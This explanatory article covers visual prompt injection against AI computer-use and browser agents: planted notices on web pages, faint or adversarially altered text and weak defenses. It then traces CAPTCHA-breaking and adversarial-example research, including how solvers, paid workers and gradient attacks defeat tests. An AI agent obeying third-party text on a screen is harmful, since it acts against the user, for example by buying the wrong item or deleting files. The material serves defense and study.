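# Visual attacks on multimodal AI agents and why perception-based defenses erode

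## How an AI agent reads a screen and where commands can enter

A visual attack on an AI agent is an attempt to steer the agent by changing what it sees. These agents run on vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, including descriptions of actions. The clearest example is a computer-use agent, which receives screenshots of a computer and operates it by mouse and keyboard, much as a person would. This appeals to developers because the agent can use software that was not built for automation, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out in *Build production agents with computer use*. It also lets anyone who can put words on the screen, such as a seller, an advertiser or the sender of an email, add text to the model's input.

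Screenshots, photographs, scanned pages and QR codes are visual channels, meaning routes by which content reaches a model as pixels. For years, CAPTCHAs protected websites by asking visitors to read warped letters, which programs read badly. Current models read well, but whether they can tell whose words they are reading depends on how a screen gets into the model.

### From screenshot to click

When a user asks a computer-use agent to find the cheapest television in an online shop, the model behind the agent only requests actions, and the developer's application carries them out on the computer. OpenAI's guide *Computer use* describes this as a loop in which the application sends the model the task, runs the requested actions in order, captures the updated screen, and sends it back, repeating until the model requests no more actions. The first request is often only for a screenshot, because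 the model has not yet received an image of the screen.

Say the screenshot shows a page of televisions at 1920 by 1080 pixels, which is more than many models accept. Anthropic's *Vision* gives two limits for the company's standard models, 1,568 pixels on the longest side and 1,568 "visual tokens" in total, so the screenshot has to shrink to 1456 by 819 to satisfy both. Anthropic's servers shrink ordinary images automatically, but the computer use interface rejects a screenshot that is too large, so the application has to shrink it first, according to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*.

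The next step has no counterpart in human reading. The system pads the image along the bottom and right edges until both sides are multiples of 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, and divides it into squares of 28 by 28. Each square, or patch, counts as one token, the unit in which a language model takes in everything (a token of text is a word or a piece of one). The number of tokens is

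⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

so the television page comes to 52 × 30, or 1,560. Newer Claude models take the same screenshot at full size, for 69 × 39, or 2,691. Many of the models in OpenAI's *Images and vision* work the same way with patches of 32 by 32. Patch borders fall wherever the grid puts them, so one patch may hold half a price and the corner of a photograph.

In a typical vision-language model, an encoder then turns each patch into a long list of numbers, in the same format that the model uses for pieces of text. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the record of earlier steps and the new screenshot now form one sequence. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, write the whole arrangement as

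*a*ₜ = π(*p*, *h*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

where *p* is the prompt (the developer's instructions plus the user's request), *h*ₜ is the history of earlier screenshots and actions, *x*ₜ is the current screenshot, and π is the model, which returns the next action *a*ₜ. The history matters more than it may seem to. Something that appeared on the third screen is usually still part of the input on the tenth, unless the application has pruned old screenshots, and on its newest models Anthropic advises developers not to prune them, for technical reasons that have nothing to do with security.

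The model returns its action as text, such as a left click at (1092, 273), with coordinates measured on the shrunken image. The application multiplies both numbers by 1920/1456, about 1.32, clicks at (1440, 360) on the real screen, and takes another screenshot. A model may also bundle a click, some typing and a fresh screenshot into one reply. This saves time, but several actions can then run before the model sees the screen again.

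Training shapes which click the model picks. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* reports that OpenAI first used supervised learning (imitation of examples) to teach Operator, an early agent, to read screens and click accurately. It then used reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to teach it to reason, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events. This adaptability complicates security, because a competent agent reads a box that blocks its way and does what the box requires. An agent that couldn't do this would be useless on online shops, which show cookie banners, region selectors and newsletter boxes.

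### Words without an author

The television page might carry a notice beside the listings, in the shop's own typeface, directing the reader to a set that isn't the cheapest. The user did not write the notice, and the shop may not have either. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) point out in *VPI-Bench*, a collection of test cases built around similar errands, that the attacker doesn't need to break in, because sellers control the content of their own shop pages and anyone can send an email.

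If the agent reports the cheapest set and mentions the notice in passing, it has treated the notice as information. If it chooses the set in the notice, it has followed a stranger's instruction instead of the user's. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats content from a third party as an instruction. It is called visual prompt injection when the content reaches the model through pixels. Security writers often add "indirect" when the attacker has no access to the AI system and only plants text for it to find, as is usual with agents.

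The notice might cover forty of the 1,560 patches. The model recovers the words from the shapes and colors in those patches, and nothing in the loop identifies who wrote them. Metadata doesn't help, because Claude receives none with an image, according to Anthropic, and a screenshot's metadata would at most identify the computer that took it. Layout is a poor clue, since whoever designs the notice can copy the shop's. The only real label is on the message that carries the screenshot. In Anthropic's interface, the image is sent as a "tool result" inside a message whose role is "user". That label is accurate but much too coarse, because it covers both the price list the agent needs to rely on and the notice it should distrust.

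Even labeling every sentence with its source might not stop a model from mistaking where it came from. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied text, where developers do mark each stretch of input with a role such as user or tool. They trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role the model was assigning to a passage. The training passages were identical under every label, so that only the label differed. When the researchers then labeled user-style text as tool output, the classifiers still identified it mostly as user text. They conclude that models infer a passage's role from its style. There is little reason to expect models to do better with words in a screenshot, which don't have role labels of their own.

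Older technologies had a similar flaw that could be fixed. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller with the right whistle could command the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) draws this comparison and explains that a new standard, Signaling System 7, ended the attack in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases have a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine treats the field as data whatever it contains.

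David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models can have a cure of this kind. According to the article, instructions and data are already different things in a database, and the fix enforces that difference. A language model only predicts the next token in a sequence, so there is no difference to enforce. David C concludes that developers should treat the model as "inherently confusable" and limit what a confused model can do.

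Some researchers still want to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model. An ordinary model represents a word the same way whether it appears in an instruction or a document. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the numbers that represent data, so that the distinction is explicit from the model's first layer onward. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training. The method requires someone to identify which tokens are data, which is easy for a screenshot because all of it is data. But this doesn't settle how the agent should treat a box with an instruction to choose a delivery region, since the agent has to follow that instruction to reach the televisions.

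### What a browser-use agent receives

A browser-use agent works inside a browser and can get a page's text and structure as well as its image. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the model can request a screenshot, the page's visible text, or its accessibility tree, which is a text outline of links, buttons and fields in which every element has a reference. To open the page for a television, for example, the model can click the element "ref_2" instead of a point on an image. A click by reference still works if the layout shifts. Where the outline doesn't cover the content, as with an embedded remote desktop, the model uses screenshots and coordinates. A computer-use agent has only screenshots and coordinates. OpenAI's current guide gives developers a similar choice between one toolset for screenshots, mouse and keyboard and another for page text, controls and tabs.

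The element list is structured text, but it isn't necessarily safer than a screenshot, because the structure identifies a button as a button and doesn't show who wrote its label. Anthropic accordingly tells developers that everything a page supplies is untrusted. A browser-use agent may even give an attacker more ways in than an agent that works only from screenshots, which never receives text that the browser doesn't draw. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security* (2025), found that Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, passed page text to its model without separating it from the user's request, and that this text could include passages invisible to the visitor.

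The television notice reaches both kinds of agent because it is on the screen as pixels and in the page as text. Cao and colleagues used this overlap to test both with the same attacks. The possible damage differs because a computer-use agent may also have access to the user's files and command line. A notice on a shopping page can therefore lead it to delete a document.

### Where human and machine perception part

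Whether anyone detects the notice depends partly on who can see it. Human and machine perception differ in three ways, and different defenses rely on each one.

People see some things on a screen that a model misses, in part because the application may shrink the screenshot before the model reads it. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840-by-2160 display, which ends up about 5 pixels wide when the screenshot is reduced to 1280 by 720. On the television page, the model might miss a line of small print saying that the cheapest set is refurbished. Some drop-down menus are also missing from the screenshot, because they belong to the operating system and the capture covers only the browser's page area. CAPTCHAs depend on this gap between people and programs, and they keep programs out only while programs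 read worse than people. Developers have a strong reason to close the gap, because agents work badly when they miss what is on the screen. Anthropic's newer models accept about three times as many patches per image as the older ones, and a zoom command lets the model request any region of the screen at full resolution.

AI agents can pick up things on a screen that people miss. An attacker can make text so faint that a shopper scrolls past it, or change pixels too slightly for a person to notice and still alter how the model interprets the image. Researchers call an image with such pixel changes an adversarial example. If a notice were hidden in either way, the user would see an ordinary page of televisions while the agent bought the wrong one, so asking the user to watch the screen would not help. Defenders look for the traces that hiding leaves behind. Du and colleagues' detector checks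 whether the fine structure of a screenshot is unusually smooth, and it reverses the contrast of pale areas to bring out text before reading it. Blurring or recompressing an image before the model receives it also depends on the attack being hidden, because it assumes that the hidden signal is more fragile than the visible content. These defenses have much less to detect or disrupt when the attacker hides nothing.

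The notice beside the listings is fully visible. A user would take it for an advertisement, but the agent treats the same words as its next step. Cao and colleagues concede that people can typically spot attacks like this with ease. Their scenario is dangerous because the user has handed over the errand and isn't watching. Sharper vision doesn't help, because the model already reads the notice correctly. It may do some harm, since a model that can read small print can also follow instructions written in it.

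The remaining defenses change how the model responds or what the application lets it do. Anthropic trains its models to resist such commands and runs classifiers over the screenshots. When a classifier detects a possible injection, it steers the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. The company still warns that instructions on webpages or in images might override the user's. The classifiers are also a perception-based defense, in that they help only while they can recognize an attack by its appearance, and a polite notice in the shop's own typeface closely resembles the shop's real content.

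OpenAI states a rule that does not depend on appearance: text in a page or document cannot grant permission, and users should confirm purchases and other steps that are hard to reverse. If the rule exists only in the model's instructions, the model reads it as text in the same sequence as the notice and may follow the notice instead. OpenAI therefore tells developers to apply such controls in the application as well. A bundle of actions can complete a purchase in a single turn, so Anthropic advises developers who ask for confirmation to do so before each action in the bundle runs. The user can then see the wrong television and its price on the screen and still refuse the purchase.

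## From 2000: CAPTCHAs and the machines that learned to solve them

Websites began to use CAPTCHAs around 2000, after programs had started filling in forms meant for people. In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. According to *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003), students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted for their school thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. Programs were also opening thousands of accounts a minute at free email services, which was a more expensive problem.

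The remedy was a test that a computer could generate and grade, and that most people could pass but current programs could not. Yahoo asked new users to type a distorted word. The search engine AltaVista had already used slightly distorted characters to stop programs from registering web pages automatically, though its designers aimed only to defeat off-the-shelf text-recognition software. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted a more rigorous basis for such tests, and their paper defines what one would have to guarantee.

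### A test built on an unsolved problem

Nobody can prove that programs will never pass a test that people pass. If the brain is a kind of program, as von Ahn and colleagues assume, then at least one program already passes. They therefore borrowed a method from cryptography and based CAPTCHAs on hard problems from AI. Cryptographers assume that some problem, such as factoring very large numbers, is too hard for an attacker, and then prove that anyone who breaks the code could also solve that problem.

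An AI problem, in their definition, consists of a set of instances, a rule for drawing instances at random, and the correct answer to each. A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it answers a random instance correctly with probability at least δ, within time τ. The problem counts as hard if no current program does this and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to write. A test is then an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions:

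- At least a share α of the human population passes it with probability greater than β.
- Anyone with a program that passes it with probability greater than η could use that program to build a (δ, τ) solution to a hard AI problem.

If α = 0.95, β = 0.9 and η = 0.01, at least 95% of people would pass more than 90% of the time, and a program that passed more than 1% of the time would amount to an advance in AI. The step from passing the test to solving the problem is called a reduction. With distorted words it is almost immediate, because passing the test requires reading them.

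Only experiments with people can establish α and β, and the results depend on who takes part. According to the paper, color-blind visitors might fail a test that relies on color, and a test of one of the senses can't serve people who lack that sense.

The definition also requires the test's code to be public, with only its random choices hidden. Von Ahn and colleagues rule out a test that draws its questions from a secret book, because an attacker who got hold of the book could pass without any progress in AI. The same problem later arose with CAPTCHAs that used photographs.

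Von Ahn and colleagues call the arrangement a "win-win situation" because either the test goes unbroken and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. They expected the second outcome sooner or later. They observed that researchers had eventually solved most precisely stated and publicized AI problems, including chess, and that many in the field thought all the hard ones would be solved too. But solving the problem benefits AI research, not the website that relied on the test, which then needs a new one. The definition doesn't guarantee lasting protection, since "hard" means hard for current programs.

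One of von Ahn and colleagues' two answers to this was to switch problems. Unlike an encrypted message, which may have to stay secret for years, a CAPTCHA only has to work at the moment someone answers it, so a site can replace a broken one without losing anything the old one protected. This works as long as there are other problems that are easy for people and hard for machines, and for which a computer can generate both the puzzles and their answers.

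The other answer was to repeat the test. If the best program passes one time in ten, a site can demand two passes in a row, which cuts the program's chance to one in a hundred. A person who passes 90% of the time then gets through only 81% of the time, so the site may prefer to set a longer series and allow some mistakes. With enough tests, it can widen any gap between people and programs as much as it likes. But the number of tests needed grows roughly with 1/(β − η)², where β is the pass rate for people and η is the pass rate for programs. If people stay at 90% while programs improve from 10% to 80%, the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1 and the series may have to be about 64 times as long, which few people would tolerate to get an email account.

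The gap was already closing when the paper appeared. It reports that Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had written a program that passed Yahoo's test about 80% of the time, and describes this as welcome progress in reading text.

### Cutting words into letters

Mori and Malik's published attack succeeded on 92% of images with a single word and 33% of images with three, according to *How to Break CaptchaStar*, a later paper on a different puzzle. In 2004 Kumar Chellapilla and Patrice Simard used machine learning to break six more text schemes, including those of Ticketmaster, Yahoo and Google.

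Traditional programs for reading distorted words first cut the image into letters, a step called segmentation, and then identify each letter. By 2005 researchers had found that programs were better than people at identifying single letters, even distorted ones. As Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues explain in *The End is Nigh* (2014), CAPTCHAs from then on relied on making segmentation difficult. Designers drew lines through the words or pushed the letters together until they overlapped (negative kerning). People can usually make out a letter partly hidden by its neighbor, but a program that cuts in the wrong place gets two pieces that match no letter.

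Programmers wrote the cutting step by hand for each scheme, so a website could defeat a solver by changing the distortion. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues describe several rounds of this in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010). They bought Xrumer, a $540 program for posting spam on forums, and confirmed that its October 2008 version could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of several major forum packages. The packages' developers soon changed their images, and by 2010 Xrumer could solve the default CAPTCHA of only one. Another program targeted reCAPTCHA, a CAPTCHA service used by many websites and bought by Google in 2009. It solved 30% of the service's early-2008 images and 18% of its late-2009 images, while people solved 75% to 90%. News of the program appeared in mid-December 2009, and by late January reCAPTCHA was showing a different kind of image.

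Motoyama and colleagues thought this race favored the defender, which is unusual in computer security. A spammer normally writes new messages and the filter has the harder job of recognizing them, but with CAPTCHAs the website produces the new material and the attacker has to recognize it. They judged that a conscientious website had largely won against CAPTCHA-solving software.

### Paying people to pass

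Attackers who couldn't write a good enough program could hire someone to read the word. Motoyama and colleagues describe how a program for opening email accounts would copy the CAPTCHA image and send it to a retail service, which charged about $2 per thousand. The service paid a worker about half that rate to type the answer, which the program then entered to open the account. A person had solved the CAPTCHA, as its designers intended, but the test couldn't detect that the person was a stranger paid by a spammer.

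The researchers tested eight such services over about five months, using images from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA. Seven answered correctly 86% to 89% of the time, and the other about 80%. The median answer took 14 seconds, well within the time most sites allowed. The services charged $1 to $20 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Workers' wages had dropped from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to about 75 cents in 2010, as recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. One service, Antigate, kept out Western visitors by asking them to type the name of Russia's prime minister in Cyrillic.

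Two years later, one such operation charged customers 70 cents to $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, according to Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs* (2012). Krebs on Security (2012) concluded that CAPTCHAs would remain ineffective against automated sign-ups and comment spam as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. Motoyama and colleagues drew a milder conclusion from similar prices. They argued that a CAPTCHA had always been more an economic barrier than a technical one. It adds a small cost to every abusive account, which deters the least profitable abuse and leaves less for a site's more intrusive defenses to catch. Their view is probably closer to the truth, but it implies that a CAPTCHA does little to protect anything worth more than a tenth of a cent to an attacker.

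### One solver for every scheme

The defender's advantage over software depended on each redesign forcing attackers to start again. Bursztein and colleagues, at Google and Stanford, removed much of that work with a program that marked every plausible cut in an image instead of deciding in advance where to cut. The program tried to read each piece that the cuts could produce, gave each reading a confidence score, and chose the sequence of pieces that read best as a whole. Bad cuts scored poorly because they produced pieces that resembled no letter. To handle lines drawn across the words, the researchers trained the program to treat a piece of line as one more character.

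They tested the same program on about 1,000 images from each scheme, retraining it each time but changing nothing else. The table gives its best result and, where there was one, an earlier solver's result.

| Scheme | Bursztein and colleagues' solver | Earlier solver |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2011 | 38.7% | 5% |
| Baidu, 2013 | 55.2% | 51% |
| CNN | 51.1% | 16% |
| eBay | 51.4% | 43% |
| Wikipedia | 28.3% | 25% |
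| reCAPTCHA, 2011 | 22.7% | 40.4% |
| reCAPTCHA, 2013 | 22.3% | none |
| Yahoo | 5.3% | none |

An earlier solver built for reCAPTCHA's 2011 images did much better on them, but its developers acknowledged that it couldn't solve CNN's. Unusually, the program's success rate went up after Baidu redesigned its CAPTCHA with hollow letters.

Google already had a far more accurate reader, which came out of its work on maps. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, set out to read house numbers in street photographs. Their neural network had no separate cutting step at all. It took in the whole picture and estimated how many digits the number had and which digit stood in each position. The probability of a complete reading is the product of these estimates:

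P(number | image) = P(length | image) × P(first digit | image) × P(second digit | image) × …

In the paper's worked example, the network assigns a 90% probability to the number having three digits and 90% to each digit in 175. The reading 175 then has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%, while the most likely four-digit reading, 1751, has about 1%. The network learned to find and separate the digits as a by-product of learning to give the right answer.

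A neural network read 96% of whole numbers correctly on a public collection of house numbers, and it matched the 98% accuracy of human operators when it skipped the few images on which its confidence was lowest. Its developers then trained a similar network on millions of reCAPTCHA images from the hardest category, and it read 99.8% of 100,000 new ones correctly.

The gap between Google's 99.8% and the 22% reported by Bursztein and colleagues is partly due to training data. Bursztein and colleagues' program learned from fewer than 1,000 images per scheme, while Google ran reCAPTCHA and had as many examples as it wanted. An outside attacker in 2013 could not easily have matched Google's result, but it showed that a machine could read the images and that the remaining obstacle was mostly the work of collecting examples. Goodfellow and colleagues stressed that reCAPTCHA as a whole still worked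 because it also weighed other evidence about each visitor, but they conceded that distorted text alone had lost much of its value as a test.

This fulfilled the second half of the win-win argument. The network read close to 100 million house numbers for Google's maps. Websites that still relied on warped words did not benefit, and attacks kept getting easier to run. *A simple generic attack on text captchas* reports success rates from 5% to 77% on schemes used by Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Amazon, with each image taking under 15 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. Google shut down the text version of reCAPTCHA in March 2018.

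### Why a few percent is enough

Yahoo's images defeated Bursztein and colleagues' program almost 95% of the time, and the researchers still classed the scheme as insecure. Their threshold, taken from earlier work, was a success rate of 1%. The reason is that a program can keep trying. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average for each pass. Abuse therefore pays when the value of a pass, *V*, satisfies

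*V* > *c* / *p*

The program took 6.2 seconds per image on a laptop. Suppose, for illustration, that such a computer costs 5 cents an hour to run. An attempt then costs a little under a hundredth of a cent, and a thousand passes cost the following:

| Success rate | Cost of 1,000 passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | $8.64 |
| 5.3% (Yahoo) | $1.62 |
| 22.3% (reCAPTCHA, 2013) | $0.39 |
| 51.4% (eBay) | $0.17 |
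| 100% | $0.09 |
| 87% (paid workers at $1 per 1,000 answers) | $1.15 |

If a spammer can make one cent from an email account, a thousand accounts bring in $10, and even a program that fails 99 times in 100 makes money. Raising accuracy from 22% to 100% saves the spammer only 30 cents per thousand accounts. Most of the damage comes from the first few percentage points of accuracy, when a website operator who looks only at the failure rate would still think the test was strong.

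The website can also raise *c* by limiting attempts. Motoyama and colleagues found that many forums blocked an internet address after five to seven failures. Suppose a spammer gets six attempts from each address, and a new address costs a tenth of a cent. At a 1% success rate, a pass now costs about 2.5 cents, and the spammer loses money. At 22%, it costs about a ninth of a cent, and spamming is still profitable. Limits on attempts are therefore quite effective against poor solvers but much less so against good ones.

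Attackers also have to pay to develop the solver. If development costs *F* and the solver delivers *N* passes before the website changes its test, this adds *F*/*N* to the cost of each pass. Motoyama and colleagues give the example of a solver that costs $10,000 and succeeds 30% of the time, in a market where workers charge 50 cents per thousand CAPTCHAs solved. The solver has to deliver 20 million passes, which takes about 67 million attempts, before it is cheaper than the workers. reCAPTCHA tended to change its images well before that. Careful sites could also spot a widely used solver because it lowered the overall share of correct answers. The owner of one solving service, whom the researchers call Mr. E, had tried software and told them it was "a big waste of time" because each new solver soon stopped working.

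That calculation explains why a general solver was a more serious threat than its 22% success rate suggests. A solver that needs only a few hundred new examples after a redesign spreads its development cost over every scheme and version, so *N* grows and *F*/*N* approaches zero. Redesigning the images had been the website's best defense, and it worked by keeping *N* small.

A website could still lower *p* by making its images harder, but that would lower people's success rate too. Bursztein and colleagues made six-letter CAPTCHAs at eight letter spacings, from no gap to an overlap of seven pixels, and had online workers try 2,000 at each spacing. They then ran their program on the same spacings. Overlap alone brought the program's success rate close to zero only on images that people solved less than 20% of the time.

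By 2023, bots were more accurate than people at reading distorted text. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) found that participants took 9 to 15 seconds on average and gave matching answers 50% to 84% of the time when answers were case-sensitive. It reports bot accuracy of 85% to 100%, mostly above 96%. The formula for the attacker's cost also applies to visitors, with time in place of money. Someone who takes 9 seconds per attempt and succeeds 84% of the time spends about 11 seconds per pass, while someone who takes 15 seconds and succeeds half the time spends 30. Across all the types in the study, average times ranged from 3.6 to 42.7 seconds per CAPTCHA. Motoyama and colleagues cite a warning from other researchers that even fairly simple tests can drive away a substantial number of customers.

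### Photographs in place of words

Website operators looked for something else that people could see and machines couldn't, and for a while the contents of photographs seemed a good choice. In Microsoft's Asirra test, visitors had to tell cats from dogs. Bursztein and colleagues recall that less than a year after its release, someone broke it with a program trained on image textures. Two teams broke a test that used video, and 23 lines of code were enough to break a third kind, in which visitors straightened a warped picture.

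Google's reCAPTCHA v2, released in 2014, used photographs more sparingly. Visitors first clicked a checkbox, and Google's risk analysis then examined the browser and its cookies, small files that identify a returning visitor. Visitors who passed this check went straight through. Others saw a sample picture, such as a glass of wine, and had to choose the matching pictures from a set of nine.

In *I Am Robot*, Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis (2016) attacked this version with tools that anyone could use. Their program used online image-description services to get a list of words for each picture, then selected the pictures whose words best matched the sample. It solved 70.78% of 2,235 live challenges, taking about 19 seconds each, and reached 83.5% on Facebook's similar test. reCAPTCHA accepted answers that included a wrong picture among the right ones, presumably because some pictures were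 too small for people to make out either.

Part of the success came from the weakness that von Ahn and colleagues had tried to exclude with their example of the secret book. A program can make a new text challenge by distorting a random word, but a picture challenge needs pictures that have already been identified, and the stock of those runs short. In 700 challenges, Sivakorn and colleagues found six pairs that were identical down to the order of the pictures. They labeled 3,000 pictures by hand, and during the live attack their program recognized 1,515 of the sample pictures from that collection, which required no progress in computer vision.

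The researchers also sent the 700 challenges to a human solving service that charged $2 per thousand. The workers solved 321 of them, or 46%, partly because 88 timed out. On the same challenges, the program averaged 67% in its best configuration, and a version that used no online services solved 42% at almost no cost. In 2010, paid workers had made solving software seem pointless, but now a program was faster and more accurate than they were, at least on a puzzle that was new to them.

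Google changed both the pictures and the risk analysis after the researchers reported their findings. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) reported that Google's later updates made ordinary image classifiers largely useless against the test, probably in part through adversarial examples. The updates gained Google some time, as distorted words had ten years before, but the same paper showed that an object detector could break the updated version. An object detector is a program that locates things within a picture instead of labeling the whole picture.

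### What a perfect score measured

By 2024 reCAPTCHA v2 used three kinds of grid. The first showed nine separate pictures, and visitors clicked those that contained a given object, such as stairs. The second divided a single picture into sixteen squares, and visitors clicked every square that contained part of an object, such as a motorcycle. The third worked like the first, but a new picture replaced each one clicked. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) tackled all three with YOLO, a family of freely available image-recognition models small enough to run on modest computers. They trained one model further on about 14,000 labeled pictures. Their main reported result is that the program solved 100% of the CAPTCHAs, compared with 68% to 71% for earlier solvers.

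These percentages don't measure the same thing. Sivakorn and colleagues counted the share of single challenges that their program solved. Plesner and colleagues let their program continue until reCAPTCHA accepted it, however many challenges that took, and in their final setup it always succeeded. Their model classified single images correctly 82.4% of the time, but a mistake usually led to another grid, so errors delayed the program without stopping it. The experiments also ran on Google's demonstration page, where there was no account or ticket to protect.

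The comparison with a human is more telling, although it involved only one volunteer. The program needed 2.71 challenges on average to get in and the volunteer needed 3.50, with a median of two for both. The difference was not statistically significant, but a CAPTCHA is supposed to tell programs from people, so it fails even if they only perform equally well.

Plesner and colleagues also tested the same image model under different conditions. When they added a real user's cookies and browsing history, the program faced an average of 2.71 challenges instead of 8.38. In another experiment, run from a single internet address, the program passed about twenty times in a row. Then reCAPTCHA kept sending challenges, and the researchers gave up after nearly 200. Since the program could still recognize images equally well, reCAPTCHA's changed estimate of who was visiting did more to stop it than the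 pictures did.

### From puzzles to risk scores

Google took this further with reCAPTCHA v3, which has no puzzle. It calculates a risk score from how a visitor interacts with a site, and the site's owner decides how to handle bad scores. Jason Polakis, one of the researchers behind the 2016 attack, had come to think it was "unrealistic" to try to tell people from bots with simple tasks, according to the summary of his talk *In Deep Trouble*.

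Visitors had reason to welcome the change. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a field study of reCAPTCHA v2, reported that 40% of participants found the picture version annoying, compared with fewer than 10% for the checkbox alone. It also estimated that people had spent about 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA in total.

A risk score relies on signs of ordinary online activity, so better machine vision alone won't defeat it, but attackers can fake some of those signs. In 2016, Sivakorn and colleagues found that Google's risk analysis accepted cookies with no browsing history. They created more than 63,000 such cookies a day from one computer, and their program could pass over 50,000 checkbox tests a day without analyzing any images. Google tightened the analysis after their report. In 2014, Bursztein and colleagues had already recommended using a visitor's reputation, but they cautioned that only large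 providers see enough traffic to do it well.

Scores are also wrong about some people. Someone who deletes cookies or has just bought a computer can look much like a bot, and has no way to prove otherwise without a puzzle to solve. Plesner and colleagues note that websites often send such visitors back to the picture grids of v2. The grids therefore stayed in use as the fallback for doubtful cases, which since 2025 have included general-purpose AI agents carrying out tasks for their users.

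## From 2013: Altered pixels and misleading labels

While websites were running out of things that people could see and machines couldn't, researchers at Google and several universities found that tiny pixel changes could make a machine mislabel an image, without any crowding or distortion. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network, labeled correctly. They searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choice. They chose "ostrich", and AlexNet gave that label to every altered photograph in their published examples. The changes averaged about 0.65% of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice.

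These were the first images to go by the name of adversarial examples. If f(x) is the network's label for an image x, and l is the label the attacker wants, the attacker looks for the smallest change r such that

f(x + r) = l

while every pixel keeps a valid brightness. Szegedy and colleagues found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

Random noise is far less harmful than changes chosen to fool a network. When the researchers added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

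The altered images also fooled networks they weren't made for, including some trained on entirely different pictures. This is called transfer, and it matters because attackers seldom have a copy of the system they want to fool. At first, transfer rates among six classifiers trained to read digits ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on which classifier the images were made to fool and which one was tested.

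### Many small pushes in one direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. Some researchers had blamed nearly the opposite, the extreme complexity of deep networks.

Take a program that tells a handwritten 3 from a 7 by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. A score above zero means 7 and a score below zero means 3. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the best plan is to brighten every pixel with a positive weight and darken every pixel with a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it rises by

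ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

Suppose the image has only four pixels, with brightness 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, and the weights are 2, −1, 3 and −2. The score is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.9, so the program outputs 3. The absolute values of the weights add up to 8, so to get a 7 the attacker has to change each pixel by more than 0.9/8, or about 11% of the brightness range, which anyone would notice. With 784 pixels, the same average weight and the same score, a change of 0.06% per pixel is enough. That is too small for an ordinary image file to record, since its brightness steps are about 0.4% apart.

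The next table shows how far the score moves when every weight has size 2 and every pixel value changes by 0.01.

| Image | Values | Shift from chosen changes | Typical shift from random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy example | 4 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Handwritten digit, 28 by 28 | 784 | 15.7 | 0.56 |
| Color screenshot, 1456 by 819 | 3,577,392 | 71,548 | 38 |

Random changes mostly cancel out, so their effect grows only with the square root of n. Real networks with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, which makes both columns grow more slowly. But the chosen changes still have √n times the effect of the random ones, or almost 1,900 times for the screenshot.

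A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but designers build it largely from parts that behave like one, because such networks are easier to train. Near any given image, an attacker can therefore treat the network as a weighted sum. The gradient supplies the weights, since it records how much the network's error J would rise if each pixel got slightly brighter. The change to the image is then

η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

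and takes a single calculation. On a real 3-versus-7 classifier, this raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The changes were a quarter of the brightness range, which is visible, but the digits were almost pure black and white and people could still read them easily. On photographs, a change about the size of the smallest brightness step was enough to alter the label given by GoogLeNet, a much larger network.

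If Goodfellow and colleagues are right, the property that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to fool. That would explain why the problem has lasted through so many generations of models.

### Defenses that hid the slope

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed adversarial training, which continually trains a network on adversarial examples made against its current version. This cut one network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly reduced its errors on ordinary digits. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, which is consistent with the table above.

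Other researchers tried to clean or scramble the image before the network processed it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven made the gradient useless, so attacks that followed it failed and the defense looked strong, even though the network was still as sensitive as before.

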